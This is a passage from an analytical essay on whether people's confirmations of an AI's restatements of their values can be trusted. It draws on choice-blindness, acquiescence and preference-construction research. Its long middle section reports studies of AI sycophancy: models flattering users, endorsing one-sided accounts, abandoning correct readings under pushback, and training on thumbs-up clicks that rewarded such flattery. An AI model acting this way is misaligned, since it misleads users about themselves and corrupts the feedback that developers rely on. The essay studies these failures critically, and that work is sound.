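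Wu's experiment is a weaker test of how people check their values than the questionnaire in the park. Annotators had never seen the texts before and had no reason to care about them afterwards. They also seem to have found the choices difficult or unimportant, since they agreed with earlier annotators' labels for the same pairs only 56.1% of the time, when about 50% would be expected by chance. An annotator who missed a swap may have forgotten which of two similar paragraphs she preferred, whereas the daughter has been thinking about her father for years. The 91% is probably a better guide to how people would treat a long page of stored notes about their formatting preferences than to how they would check their values.

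Wu also measured how such mistakes affect the training of a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices to score new answers. When Wu swapped the labels on 10% of the training pairs, a small reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. A developer who watched that figure would be unlikely to suspect a problem with the data.

In a separate experiment, Wu gave 15 AI models the same kind of choice and then calmly told each one that it had preferred the other answer. Nine of them accepted the false report no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. The models had an advantage over the human annotators, because their original choice and reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu had them give only a bare choice at first, without reasons, four models accepted the false report significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1 went from 1.5% to 51.7%.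 These are mostly older models, and none of this tells us how people behave. It does suggest that a developer who wants a second model to check restatements should give it the person's full reasons as well as her conclusion. (When Wu openly pressed the models to reconsider a choice, most gave way, which is sycophancy and a separate problem.)

### People who notice and say nothing

Most choice-blindness experiments count only the changes that people report. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) argue that many participants notice the change and keep quiet. They had 41 people choose between photographs and 23 choose between faces on a computer, which displayed the rejected picture in place of the chosen one in eight of 30 trials. People reported 56% of the swaps with photographs and 60% with faces. Afterwards, the researchers told participants about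 the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

People later picked out 65.5% of the swaps they had not reported. Pupils widen in surprise, and theirs had widened more at swapped pictures than at the pictures they had chosen, even when they said nothing. In the photograph experiment, ten people never objected, and nine of them said they had taken the swaps to be part of the experiment. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key or the computer had made an error. One participant exclaimed at the first two wrong pictures and then explained why they were the better choice.

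The 65.5% combines two very different results. People identified 115 of the 138 unreported swaps with photographs, but only 20 of the 68 with faces. Some may also have worked out the answer after hearing about the trick. Grassi and colleagues call their evidence conclusive. That seems fair for the claim that some people notice a swap without saying so, but too strong for any claim about how common this is with opinions. In the moral questionnaire, few people said afterwards that they had sensed something wrong, even though the researchers gave them several chances and saying so would have spared them some embarrassment.

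Some people in the political experiments may also have noticed changes without saying so. In Argentina, people who accepted an altered answer rated their confidence in it at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 80 for unaltered answers at a similar point on the scale. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection, but some of these people may have consciously felt unsure and not bothered to change anything. Either way, a six-point gap is too small for a developer to identify which restatement is wrong.

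The reason for a person's silence makes no difference to a stored summary, but it matters for the design of the check. In the photograph experiment, only 10 of the 41 people reported the first swap, although 31 later identified it, and reports became more common as the swaps went on. People seem to have waited until they were sure that the fault wasn't theirs. If a model shows the daughter only one restatement, it does so when people are least likely to object.

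### Whether there was a firm opinion to defend

Someone who accepts a reversal may have had no firm opinion. She might have ticked 7 only because the form asked for a number, and been almost as happy with 3. On this view, she accepts the reversal because her attitude is weak, not because her eyesight or memory failed. Some participants in the picture experiments gave a similar explanation, saying the two images were so similar that they had just picked one.

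The philosophical paper *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?* sets out a related alternative to the usual interpretation, *choice error*, in which a person is wrong about what her choice is. On the *choice change* interpretation, her choice has changed by the time she gives her reasons, and she is right about what it is now but unaware that it changed. If so, the person in the park who defends surveillance is sincerely reporting an opinion she has just acquired.

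Several findings suggest that weak attitudes explain part of the effect. In the Swedish tablet experiments, people's confidence averaged 70 and 77 out of 100 in the opinions they defended, but 56 and 58 in those they did not. Larger commitments also changed little. In Argentina, none of the people tested face to face switched candidate, even after the researchers told them that their answers favoured the other one. In the American experiments, people who had just explained their supposed open-mindedness still rated the candidates much as the control group did. Grassi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people noticed nearly all the changes to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, which is hard to be mistaken about.

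But weak attitudes can't explain all the missed reversals. People missed nearly a third of the reversals of their most extreme moral ratings. In the tablet experiments, unaltered opinions hardly changed on average over a week, which would be surprising if people were making them up on the spot. Hall and colleagues also point out that if accepting a reversal proves someone had no real attitude, then about half of their participants had none on some of the most discussed moral questions in the country, and most surveys ask about things people care about much less.

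They also suggest, more generously, that a person who can find reasons for either side of a question as complicated as the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians may be thinking better than one whose view never changes. Similarly, the daughter may be able to argue sincerely that family comes first and, an hour later, that she can't look after anyone if she gives up the work that keeps her sane.

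Her agreement may be sensible, but if she would have accepted "You put career above family" just as readily, her yes to the opposite sentence doesn't show that she ranks family above career. She may know her own values well but have no general ranking of these two, and a good check would let her say so.

### The tendency to agree

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, can affect a person who has noticed nothing as well as one who has doubts. Survey researchers measure it by giving one random half of a sample a statement and the other half its opposite. Suppose that a share *a* of people agree with anything, and that a share *t* of the rest really hold the view. Then:

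agreement with the statement = a + (1 − a) × t

agreement with its opposite = a + (1 − a) × (1 − t)

The two agreement rates add up to 1 + *a*, so whatever exceeds 100% is acquiescence. If 60% of one half of the sample agree that caring for a parent should come before a career, and 55% of the other half agree that it should not, the total is 115% and *a* is 15%. The share of the remaining people who really hold the first view is (60 − 15) ÷ 85, or about 53%. The method works only if the statements are true opposites. Someone who thinks that family and career matter equally can reject both "family matters more" and "career matters more", which would make the estimate of *a* too low.

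Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, ran experiments of this kind with yes–no questions. They found that acquiescence can raise the apparent share of people who hold some conspiratorial beliefs by around 50%, so a belief that 20% of people hold might appear in a survey at 30%. The 50% figure is for the worst affected beliefs, and many of those questions concerned things respondents had probably never thought about.

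It is less clear who acquiesces most. In Hill and Roberts's data, the effect was largest among younger people and among the very liberal and very conservative. In the IGCC interview *American Endorsement of Conspiracy Theories Is Smaller Than You Think*, Seth Hill called the result for ideologues surprising, since one might expect people with strong political views to answer more consistently. In 2025 Hill and Roberts published a correction because the survey company had recorded the education of 14 respondents as −3105 and nobody had noticed. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* then traced an apparent link between education and acquiescence to inattentive and fraudulent respondents in the original panel, a problem that attention checks did not fully solve.

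If much of the measured acquiescence comes from people clicking through a survey for money, the daughter should be less prone to it, because she started the conversation out of worry about her father. A user interrupted by a pop-up request to approve a summary may be more prone to it.

Willem Saris and colleagues argued in 2010 that agree/disagree questions take more work to answer than direct questions. To respond to "You put family above career", the daughter has to understand the sentence, decide where she stands on family and career, and then judge whether her position is close enough to the sentence to count as agreement. If that last step is too much trouble, she can just say yes. If the model asked, "When your father and your job conflict, which do you usually put first?", she could report her position directly, and there would be no statement to agree with. Saris and colleagues compared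 the two formats and found that direct questions measured people's opinions better.

*Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* reports that political scientists often overlook acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, when they use agree/disagree scales to measure such things as populism and sexism. "Is that right?" after a restatement is also an agree/disagree question, with only two answers. The chatbot in Barari and colleagues' survey asked much the same question, and the researchers attributed people's readiness to accept its categories to acquiescence.

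### Politeness and candour with machines

People might also say yes to a model out of politeness. In 1999, Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney reported that people rated a computer more highly when that computer asked for the rating than when they answered on paper or at a different computer. People may have outgrown this, since Evelien Heyselaar repeated the experiment with desktop computers and reported in 2023 that the effect no longer appeared. But the old finding may still apply to a chatbot that uses the first person and thanks people for sharing, because it is much more like a person than a desktop computer is.

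Other research suggests people are franker with machines. Gale Lucas and colleagues (2014) had people talk to an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed a computer was running it were less afraid of disclosing things about themselves, and tried less to make a good impression, than those who believed a person was.

These findings are compatible because Lucas and colleagues studied what people reveal about themselves, while Nass and colleagues studied whether people criticise the machine that is asking. Correcting a restatement can involve both. If the daughter replies, "Actually, I've usually put work first," she admits something unflattering and tells the model it was wrong. Talking to a machine should make the admission easier, even if politeness makes the criticism slightly harder. If she only needs to say, "I said Dad, not family," she has nothing unflattering to admit, so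 greater frankness doesn't help.

The choice-blindness experiments don't settle whether politeness stops people from correcting a wrong restatement. Americans made far more corrections online than face to face, but the online version also told them to check their answers. In Argentina, the rates were 40% face to face and 45% online, and some of the online changes weren't detections. On this evidence, politeness towards the model is probably a smaller problem than inattention or the wish to get on with the conversation. It is also easy to guard against. People could confirm or correct the summary on a plain form outside the chat, so that they wouldn't be criticising the chatbot directly.

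### Better ways to ask

A developer could show the person's own words beside the restatement. The moral questionnaire and Wu's experiment both depended on hiding what the person had really read or chosen. If participants had seen the original next to the altered version, they would only have needed to compare the two. The daughter could see that she wrote "Dad" and "my job" where the model wrote "family" and "career". Showing the original helps people notice a wrong restatement, but it doesn't help them object to it. It also only checks whether the restatement is faithful to the person's words, not whether it describes their values accurately.

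Another option is to offer several restatements and ask which fits best:

- "When your father and your job conflict, your father comes first."
- "When your father and your job conflict, your job comes first."
- "You're torn between them and haven't decided."
- "None of these. I'd put it differently."

A person's choice here is more informative than a yes. An agreeable person has no single statement to accept, and someone who has no ranking can say so. Someone who picks at random without reading has a one-in-four chance of choosing the model's preferred version, whereas someone who habitually says yes would confirm it every time.

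An option's position in the list can affect whether people choose it. Wu recounts a classic experiment in which people examined four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one, without ever mentioning position as a reason. So the model should shuffle the options. It should also make them equally pleasant to read, or people will choose the most flattering. Even when all the substantive options are wrong, people may avoid "None of the above", as Barari and colleagues' respondents did.

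The easiest change is to replace "Is that right?" with "What did I get wrong?" The new question implies that there is a mistake, so the daughter can object without seeming difficult, and she can't answer it with a yes. The American experiments offer some support. The online participants, who corrected 41% of the changes, had been told that the order of the questions sometimes influences people and that they should take a second look. Strandberg and colleagues think this may have made them more attentive, but they list other possible reasons for the gap, including that people find a software error easier to believe than a sheet of paper that changes by itself, and that the online group didn't have to defend each answer aloud.

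Asking people to explain an answer is riskier than asking them to find fault with it. In the tablet experiments, half of the participants had to give reasons for their answers. They corrected about ten percentage points more of the altered answers than the others did, but this difference could be due to chance. When they accepted a false answer, their opinions moved about ten points further towards it than the opinions of participants who had only acknowledged it. If a model wrongly tells the daughter "You put family above career" and then asks "Why is that?", she may persuade herself that it is true.

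Asking "What did I get wrong?" will also produce some unnecessary corrections. Someone who would have said yes to the old question to be agreeable may now look for a fault for the same reason. People in Argentina asked to change 7% of unaltered answers, which gives a rough idea of how often this might happen. If 20 of 100 restatements were wrong, and people changed answers at the Argentine rates, they would correct nine of the 20 and also change five or six of the 80 that were right. Some of those extra changes would be real second thoughts. To identify them, the model could keep both versions and ask the daughter whether it had misunderstood her or she had changed her mind.

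## Whether the model flatters the person or gives way to them

Even a careful reader who is willing to object may accept a wrong restatement if it pleases her. *Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to please or agree with its user even when this makes it less accurate, therefore harms the check more than ordinary error does. If the model's mistakes were unflattering as often as flattering, the daughter would probably catch many of the unflattering ones, but she has much less reason to question the ones that flatter her.

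### Flattery, agreement and giving way

The model can describe her as nobler than her words support, for example by saying "You'd give up anything for the people you love." When she said she couldn't live with her father being alone, she may have been expressing devotion or dreading the guilt she would feel. "You feel guilty about your father" would also go beyond what she said, but she would probably question it.

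The model can also agree with her view of herself. She mentioned that her sister calls her dramatic, and said that money isn't the point. Suppose the model writes, "You see your father's situation more clearly than your sister does, and money doesn't influence you." The remark about money is so close to her own words that someone checking it against the transcript would find little wrong with it. But the model has presented her opinion of herself as its own finding. If she says yes, the record will look like two parties agreeing, when she is only agreeing with her own opinion.

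The model can also drop a correct reading as soon as the person objects. For example, it writes, "You'd hate to give up your job, but you might do it if your father would otherwise be alone." She replies that the job doesn't matter. The model apologises and offers "Your family is everything to you", which she accepts. If the system keeps only the final version, the exchange looks like a successful correction.

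Agreement isn't always sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only *inappropriate agreement* as sycophancy, where a model endorses something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. When the daughter says she would hate to give up her job, the model has no reason to doubt her.

### How approval becomes a reward

A chatbot trained on people's choices between answers, or on their thumbs-up clicks, learns to please if people sometimes prefer a pleasing answer to a correct one. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues argued this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) and found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. Those assistants often abandoned correct answers to factual questions when a user asked something like "Are you sure?", according to *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in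 LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025).

More recent evidence suggests that human approval only sometimes teaches models to flatter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large datasets of people's choices between answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

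The exceptions matter for values. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Annotators for Community Alignment, a project designed to study diverse values, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The daughter is more like the Arena voters, because she judges the answer as a user and nobody has asked her to think about what a good answer would be.

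The best-documented failure began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

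Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it largely because of their response, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI couldn't detect the sycophancy from the users' approval, because the sycophancy was part of what they liked. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reproduces a comment by Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who helped design the values cards, in which he called it "risky" to include thumbs-up data at all.

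A developer could repeat this mistake with confirmations. The developer still receives only a click when someone answers yes to "Is that right?", though a yes looks safer than a thumbs-up because the question is about accuracy. Suppose people like the daughter accept "You put family above career" nine times in ten, and "You're torn between your father and your job" seven times in ten. A model rewarded for each yes will learn to write the first sentence, although the second is closer to what she said. The same will happen at a company that never trains on confirmations but keeps whichever version of its product gets more of them.

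Users' ratings of Claude raise a similar concern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations that might distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example because Claude declared someone's partner "toxic" without helping the user work out what they themselves valued. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. But among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than usual. Users may have been glad to hand over a hard decision, but a developer who trained on their ratings would still reward the behaviour.

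### How sycophantic current models are

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a set of tests called ELEPHANT to measure how far models protect a user's *face*, the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. Eight models answered 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had also answered. The models offered emotional validation 76% of the time, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing of the problem 90% of the time, compared with 60% for people.

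Those models are now old. Klem and Peters (2026) adapted ELEPHANT for four newer ones in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. They used 1,000 posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, all by writers the forum had judged to be at fault. They checked whether each model validated the writer, softened its criticism or accepted the writer's framing. They also described 1,000 other conflicts to each model twice, once from each side, and counted how often it cleared both parties of blame.

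Most researchers test models through an API, the connection that software developers use. Klem and Peters also tested the chat websites that the public uses. The table pools all four measures.

| Model | Sycophantic on the chat website | Sycophantic through the API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

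Some of the behavior these figures count would be harmless in a restatement. Softened criticism can be ordinary tact, and a restatement should report how the daughter frames her problem. Telling both sides of a conflict that they are not in the wrong is harder to excuse, and DeepSeek did so in 43% of conflicts on its website and 82% through its API. If the daughter and her sister each described their argument to such a model, each might receive a restatement in which she was the reasonable one.

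Rates are lower in real conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic grader to look for sycophancy in about 38,000 conversations from March and April in which people asked what they should do. It found sycophancy in 9% of all these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate for conversations about a father and a sister is probably closer to 25%.

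Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship problems. It tested them by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. A Claude model graded the responses, and Anthropic notes that other changes between the two versions may have contributed to the drop. In June 2026, Anthropic described sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6.

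So sycophancy has probably fallen in Claude, but the studies don't establish a general trend because they measure different things. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages containing claims that were false, disputed or impossible to verify. When the models had no information about the user, they agreed inappropriately between 0.2% and 48% of the time, and some Claude models had rates near the low end. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the 14, has a rate of 63.8% in the table above. A model can be good at refusing to endorse doubtful claims and still soften its criticism or accept a one-sided story.

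### Memory makes agreement more likely

An assistant that knows something about a person may be more likely to agree with them. Jain and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, then generated personal advice from five models with and without those chats as context. Adding a memory profile, a short summary of the user, increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4. It made no significant difference for GPT 5.1.

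Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar effect with invented users. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed directly before the message, raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of someone else had little effect. A long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement, but a long personal one raised it by about two points, so length alone doesn't seem to explain the increase.

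This could create a feedback loop when a system stores restatements. Once the daughter confirms "You put family above career", the system adds the sentence to her profile, and the model reads it before describing her again. If the profile makes the model more agreeable, her second yes is partly a result of her first. Nobody appears to have tested this, but a developer could avoid the risk by having the model write each restatement from the current conversation alone and compare it with the stored one afterwards.

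### What flattery does to people's judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those whose actions it endorsed rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated its answers higher in quality.

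In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in conflicts where forum users had judged the person in their position to be wrong. They still rated the answer that took their side more highly. Participants often called the sycophantic chatbots "objective" or "fair", even when the chatbots had only echoed their views. Such a rating is much like confirming that a model has restated one's values correctly, and here the ratings favoured the answer less likely to be right.

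The experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they don't show how much flattery adds to a plain description. The researchers had no neutral condition because people often took neutral answers as approval. People may take restatements the same way. The daughter, for example, may hear "You put family above career" as a compliment even if it was meant only as a summary.

### What nobody has measured

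All of these studies concern advice, opinions or claims. No published experiment appears to have measured sycophancy in restatements of a person's values. It seems reasonable to infer that it occurs there too, since the same models talk to the same people about equally personal subjects. But the rates may be lower, because a model has less occasion for praise when summarising than when giving advice.

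The closest study, by Yun and colleagues, can't settle whether the model flatters people or gives way to them. It found a moderate correlation (about 0.58) between a model's ratings of people's values and those people's own ratings. Flattery could explain some of the mismatch, but so could ordinary error, and people may flatter themselves when they fill in a questionnaire. In one case the model made an unflattering error, mistaking a man's teasing for a desire for power.

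Flattery and giving way would both be fairly easy to test directly. To test for flattery, a researcher could give a model the daughter's three sentences and ask for two descriptions of what she values, one addressed to her and one for a colleague who will never show it to her. Judges who don't know the intended reader could then rate how favourable each description is. If the description addressed to the person is consistently rated more favourable over many such pairs, the model is adjusting it to please, since the evidence is the same for both. To test for giving way, the researcher could have people reject correct and incorrect restatements in the same words, and count how often the model abandons each kind.

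### When the person rejects a faithful restatement

Suppose the model writes, "You'd hate to give up your job, but you couldn't live with your father being alone." This is almost word for word what the daughter said. She replies, "No, that's wrong. I don't care about the job."

The argument for yielding is that she has authority over her own values. She may have exaggerated, or realised on reading her words that she no longer feels that way. Sharma and colleagues hold that values are "something that each person must discover for themselves", and warn that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements risks disempowering the user, even if it means well. A model that argues with her about what she cares about comes close to substituting its judgement for hers. If she is tired, she may give in, and the system would then store the model's opinion as hers.

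The argument for standing firm is that she did say it. Her authority over what she values doesn't extend to what she typed two minutes ago. If the model deletes the job from the stored text, nobody who reads it will know that she hesitated, including the daughter herself when she considers the promotion a year later.

Models also tend to give way too easily. In Anthropic's conversations, Claude was sycophantic 18% of the time when people pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that inappropriate agreement averaged 34% when users seemed unreceptive to disagreement and 14% when they seemed open to it. In Wu's experiment, the typical model abandoned its own choice about nine times in ten under open pressure. So if a model tells the daughter "You're right, I misread you", that is very weak evidence that it misread her.

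The two arguments are compatible because her objection is evidence about the restatement's accuracy, while the transcript is evidence about its faithfulness. The model can take both into account by asking about the discrepancy: "You said earlier that you'd hate to give up your job. Did I make too much of that, or do you see it differently now?" She might answer that she only said it to sound responsible, that she has just decided to resign, or that it's the salary she would miss. She might also admit that the sentence is true and that she doesn't like how it sounds. The right restatement depends on her answer, which the model wouldn't learn if it simply gave way.

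When a person rejects a restatement, the model should question her answer only once, because a second challenge begins to look like an attempt to wear her down. If she still rejects the restatement, the model should act on her answer and keep her earlier remark only as a dated quotation that she can see and delete.

The model should also hold more firmly to a restatement of something the person said, which it can quote, than to one it inferred. If it inferred "It matters to you to have an income of your own" and she says no, it should drop the claim. It will sometimes drop a true claim this way, as with the woman who is frightened of being poor again, but that seems better than keeping a theory about someone after she has rejected it.

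Anthropic describes a model doing something like this. A user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user pushed back. Opus 4.7 reassured the user that the messages weren't clingy, but said that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Anthropic chose the example to illustrate an improvement, so it shows that a current model can do this, but not how often.

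### Which remedies are likely to work

Neutral wording will help only if it changes what the restatement claims. Cheng and colleagues compared warm, human-like answers with flat, machine-like ones and found that tone did not significantly change how much an endorsement swayed people's view of the conflict. A model that flatly tells the daughter she puts family first may therefore please her as much as one that says it warmly. The model would do better to keep her own verbs, since "hate to" and "couldn't live with" make a nobler reading less likely.

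Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A developer could change the content directly by requiring the model to include anything the person reported that doesn't fit the main description well, such as the sister's complaint. The model might then overcorrect. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, meaning excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing ones. Adding a discreditable motive that the daughter never mentioned is no more faithful than adding a noble one, so any unflattering facts the model includes should be ones she supplied.

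Warning people about flattery seems to do little. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment that compared three kinds of label with none. The labels changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them.

The strongest precaution is never to reward a model when a person confirms its restatement. The developer would lose some useful information, since a rejection often means that something went wrong. But training a model to avoid rejections gives it the same incentive as training it to win confirmations. Developers can still read the rejected restatements to find out what went wrong, and use what they learn to write better instructions or tests.

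The developer would then need another source of reward, most obviously a second model that grades the restatements. That can bring sycophancy back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 admirable qualities, such as supportiveness and empathy, that they thought likely to favour sycophancy, and had a model write grading instructions for them. They used the instructions to train a small Llama model. It agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the instructions promoted the quality, and 36.9% when they promoted its opposite. One set of instructions rewarded answers that "treat the user as the authority on their own situation", which a developer building a tool to restate values might easily write in good faith. A safer grader would compare each restatement with the transcript without being told whether the person confirmed it.

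## Whether being restated changes the values

A careful restatement, free of flattery, can still mislead, because reading it may change the reader's mind. If the daughter had no general ranking of family and career when she began to type, "You put family above career" may have given her one. Her yes would then be true, but partly because the model suggested the ranking. Taking her yes as evidence that the restatement was accurate assumes that this doesn't happen.

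### Whether the value was there before the question

Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler made a point about values with a joke about three baseball umpires, which the psychologist Paul Slovic quotes in *The Construction of Preference*. One umpire calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." A value might likewise take shape only when someone asks about it. Or it might already exist, as a body temperature does before anyone measures it, and the person can report it with some error.

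Slovic thinks people often construct their preferences while answering, because their answers change with the form of the question. He and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino two bets. The safe bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. The bets have the same average value:

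safe bet: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 9 chips

long shot: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 9 chips

When people chose between a safe bet and a long shot, they picked each about equally often. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% wanted more money for the long shot. Economists repeated such experiments with larger stakes and clearer instructions, expecting the inconsistency to disappear, but for years it didn't. Researchers finally eliminated it in markets where people played repeatedly, saw their results and lost a lot of money for being inconsistent, and nobody gets that kind of training in deciding whether a parent or a job matters more.

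Other experiments come closer to values. In one, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. 41% of them reversed their preference this way. The researchers had predicted this because they thought that choosing makes people look for reasons, and that the reasons for clean air are nobler. In another experiment, people chose between two road safety programmes, and 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied the same choice.

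"Which matters more to you, your father or your job?" also has a nobler answer, "my father." If the model instead asked the daughter how many hours of work a week she would give up to be with him, her answer might seem to put her job first, though she wouldn't be lying in either case.

These findings don't show that people have no values until someone asks. People have little reason to prefer one of two bets with the same average value, and Slovic's claim is mainly about complex and perhaps unfamiliar decisions. The daughter has known her father all her life, and she probably had a settled concern for him and attachment to her work, but no settled view of how much of one she would give up for the other. "You put family above career" describes that trade-off, which is the part of her values she is most likely to have made up on the spot.

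The sociologists Holstein and Gubrium take a similar view of interviews. In *The active interview*, they describe the interviewer and the person answering as collaborators who "actively construct a story and its meaning", a process often called co-construction. A story made this way can still be true. For example, two people may work out together where one of them left her keys, but where the keys are doesn't depend on their conversation.

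The philosopher Charles Taylor argues in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* that feelings depend more on how they are described than an object such as a key does. A reader may learn of an emotion from a powerful novel, and nobody can then neatly separate her getting better at identifying it from her becoming able to feel it. But Taylor denies that believing a description of oneself makes it true. People gladly accept some descriptions of themselves that others can judge inauthentic, "in bad faith, or just wrong-headed". When someone does come to see herself clearly, he says, the insight "changes the object known".

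If Taylor is right, the daughter can be wrong about herself, and a good description can also change her. A developer therefore can't dismiss every change as contamination.

### The argument against counting her yes

The objection to the daughter's yes can be set out in four premises:

1. Before she read the restatement, she had no settled ranking of family and career.
2. Reading it helped her form one, and her yes reports the ranking she has just formed.
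3. If she had read a different restatement, equally faithful to her words, she would have formed a different ranking and said yes to that.
4. If she would have said yes either way, her yes is no reason to prefer the restatement she happened to read.

Therefore her yes doesn't independently confirm the restatement.

The fourth premise is hard to dispute. If a teacher dictates an answer and the pupil repeats it, that doesn't prove the pupil already knew it. The first premise is rarely true without qualification. If the daughter already had a settled concern, her yes can still confirm the part of the sentence that states it.

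Most of the disagreement should be about the third. If any reasonable summary, or an evening's conversation with her sister, would have led her to the same ranking, then her own concerns explain the ranking, and the model only helped her reach it sooner. Her yes would still be evidence of what she was ready to conclude, but not of what she had already concluded.

How much this difference matters depends on who is using the answer. An assistant that advises her tomorrow mainly needs her current values. A researcher who wants to know what Americans value can't use a ranking that the interview produced, just as a pollster can't use opinions that the poll changed.

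### When a yes is a commitment

A defender of the procedure can reply that people reflect in order to form clearer views. The daughter might talk to a friend for the same reason, and nobody would object if she came away with a new opinion. On this view, she can commit herself to the restated values by saying yes to them, even when her answer doesn't show what she valued before.

The philosopher Richard Moran developed the best-known version of this idea. Strijbos and de Bruin (2015) explain in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping* that, for Moran, a person normally answers whether she believes something by considering whether it is true, rather than by examining herself. If someone asks the daughter whether her father should come before her job, she will think about his evenings and her work, and her answer will make up her mind. She has authority over that answer because, as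 Moran puts it, "it is his business what he thinks about something". Saying yes is then more like deciding than like reporting a view she already held.

Critics think this account describes only some of what goes on in a mind. Moya (2006), in *Moran on Self-Knowledge, Agency and Responsibility*, argues that it risks circularity or regress for beliefs people form by deliberating and is inadequate for beliefs they form in other ways. The second objection seems stronger for values, since the daughter surely didn't come to love her father by weighing reasons. Moran (2007) replied to the related charge that his view is too rationalistic by saying that reason "comes in many varieties, some more articulate than others". That reply helps his view, but it also weakens the case for treating a model's articulate sentence as an expression of her values.

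Moran also points out that some self-descriptions are easier than others to make true by believing them. Someone who comes to believe she is ambivalent has some doubt, so she is at least a little ambivalent, but someone who believes she is wholehearted may be deceiving herself. This complicates the advice to prefer cautious restatements. If the model tells the daughter "You're torn" and she believes it, she can hardly be entirely wrong, even if she was settled a minute ago. Accepting "You put family above career" doesn't by itself give her a settled priority.

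Strijbos and de Bruin, drawing on the philosopher Victoria McGeer, say that a person earns authority over a self-description partly by living up to it. They imagine someone who sincerely concludes, again and again, that time with the children matters more than promotion, but keeps working late. Eventually the person's spouse stops listening. To make the conclusion true, the person has to change the habits behind the long hours, because repeating it isn't enough.

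They also imagine a shopper in the stockings experiment who says she chose a pair for its knit, when she actually chose it because of its position on the table. Afterwards she keeps buying that knit and recommends it to friends. Her explanation of the first choice was wrong, but her claim to prefer the knit has since become true. The daughter could make the model's sentence true in the same way.

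This is a good defence of some confirmations, but when she says yes, there is very little evidence of whether she will keep her commitment. She also has to know that she is making one. "Is that right?" sounds like a question about a fact, and someone who clicks yes to get on with the conversation hasn't committed to anything. A developer who wants a commitment could ask, "Is this how you want to decide about the promotion?"

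### Counsellors and doctors

People who help others decide have long faced this problem. Slovic describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument about doctors who inform patients and leave the choice of treatment to them. If patients construct their preferences while the doctor explains the options, the doctor is helping to construct those preferences. MacLean thinks doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, which takes more conversation than usual, but he offers no simple rules for it.

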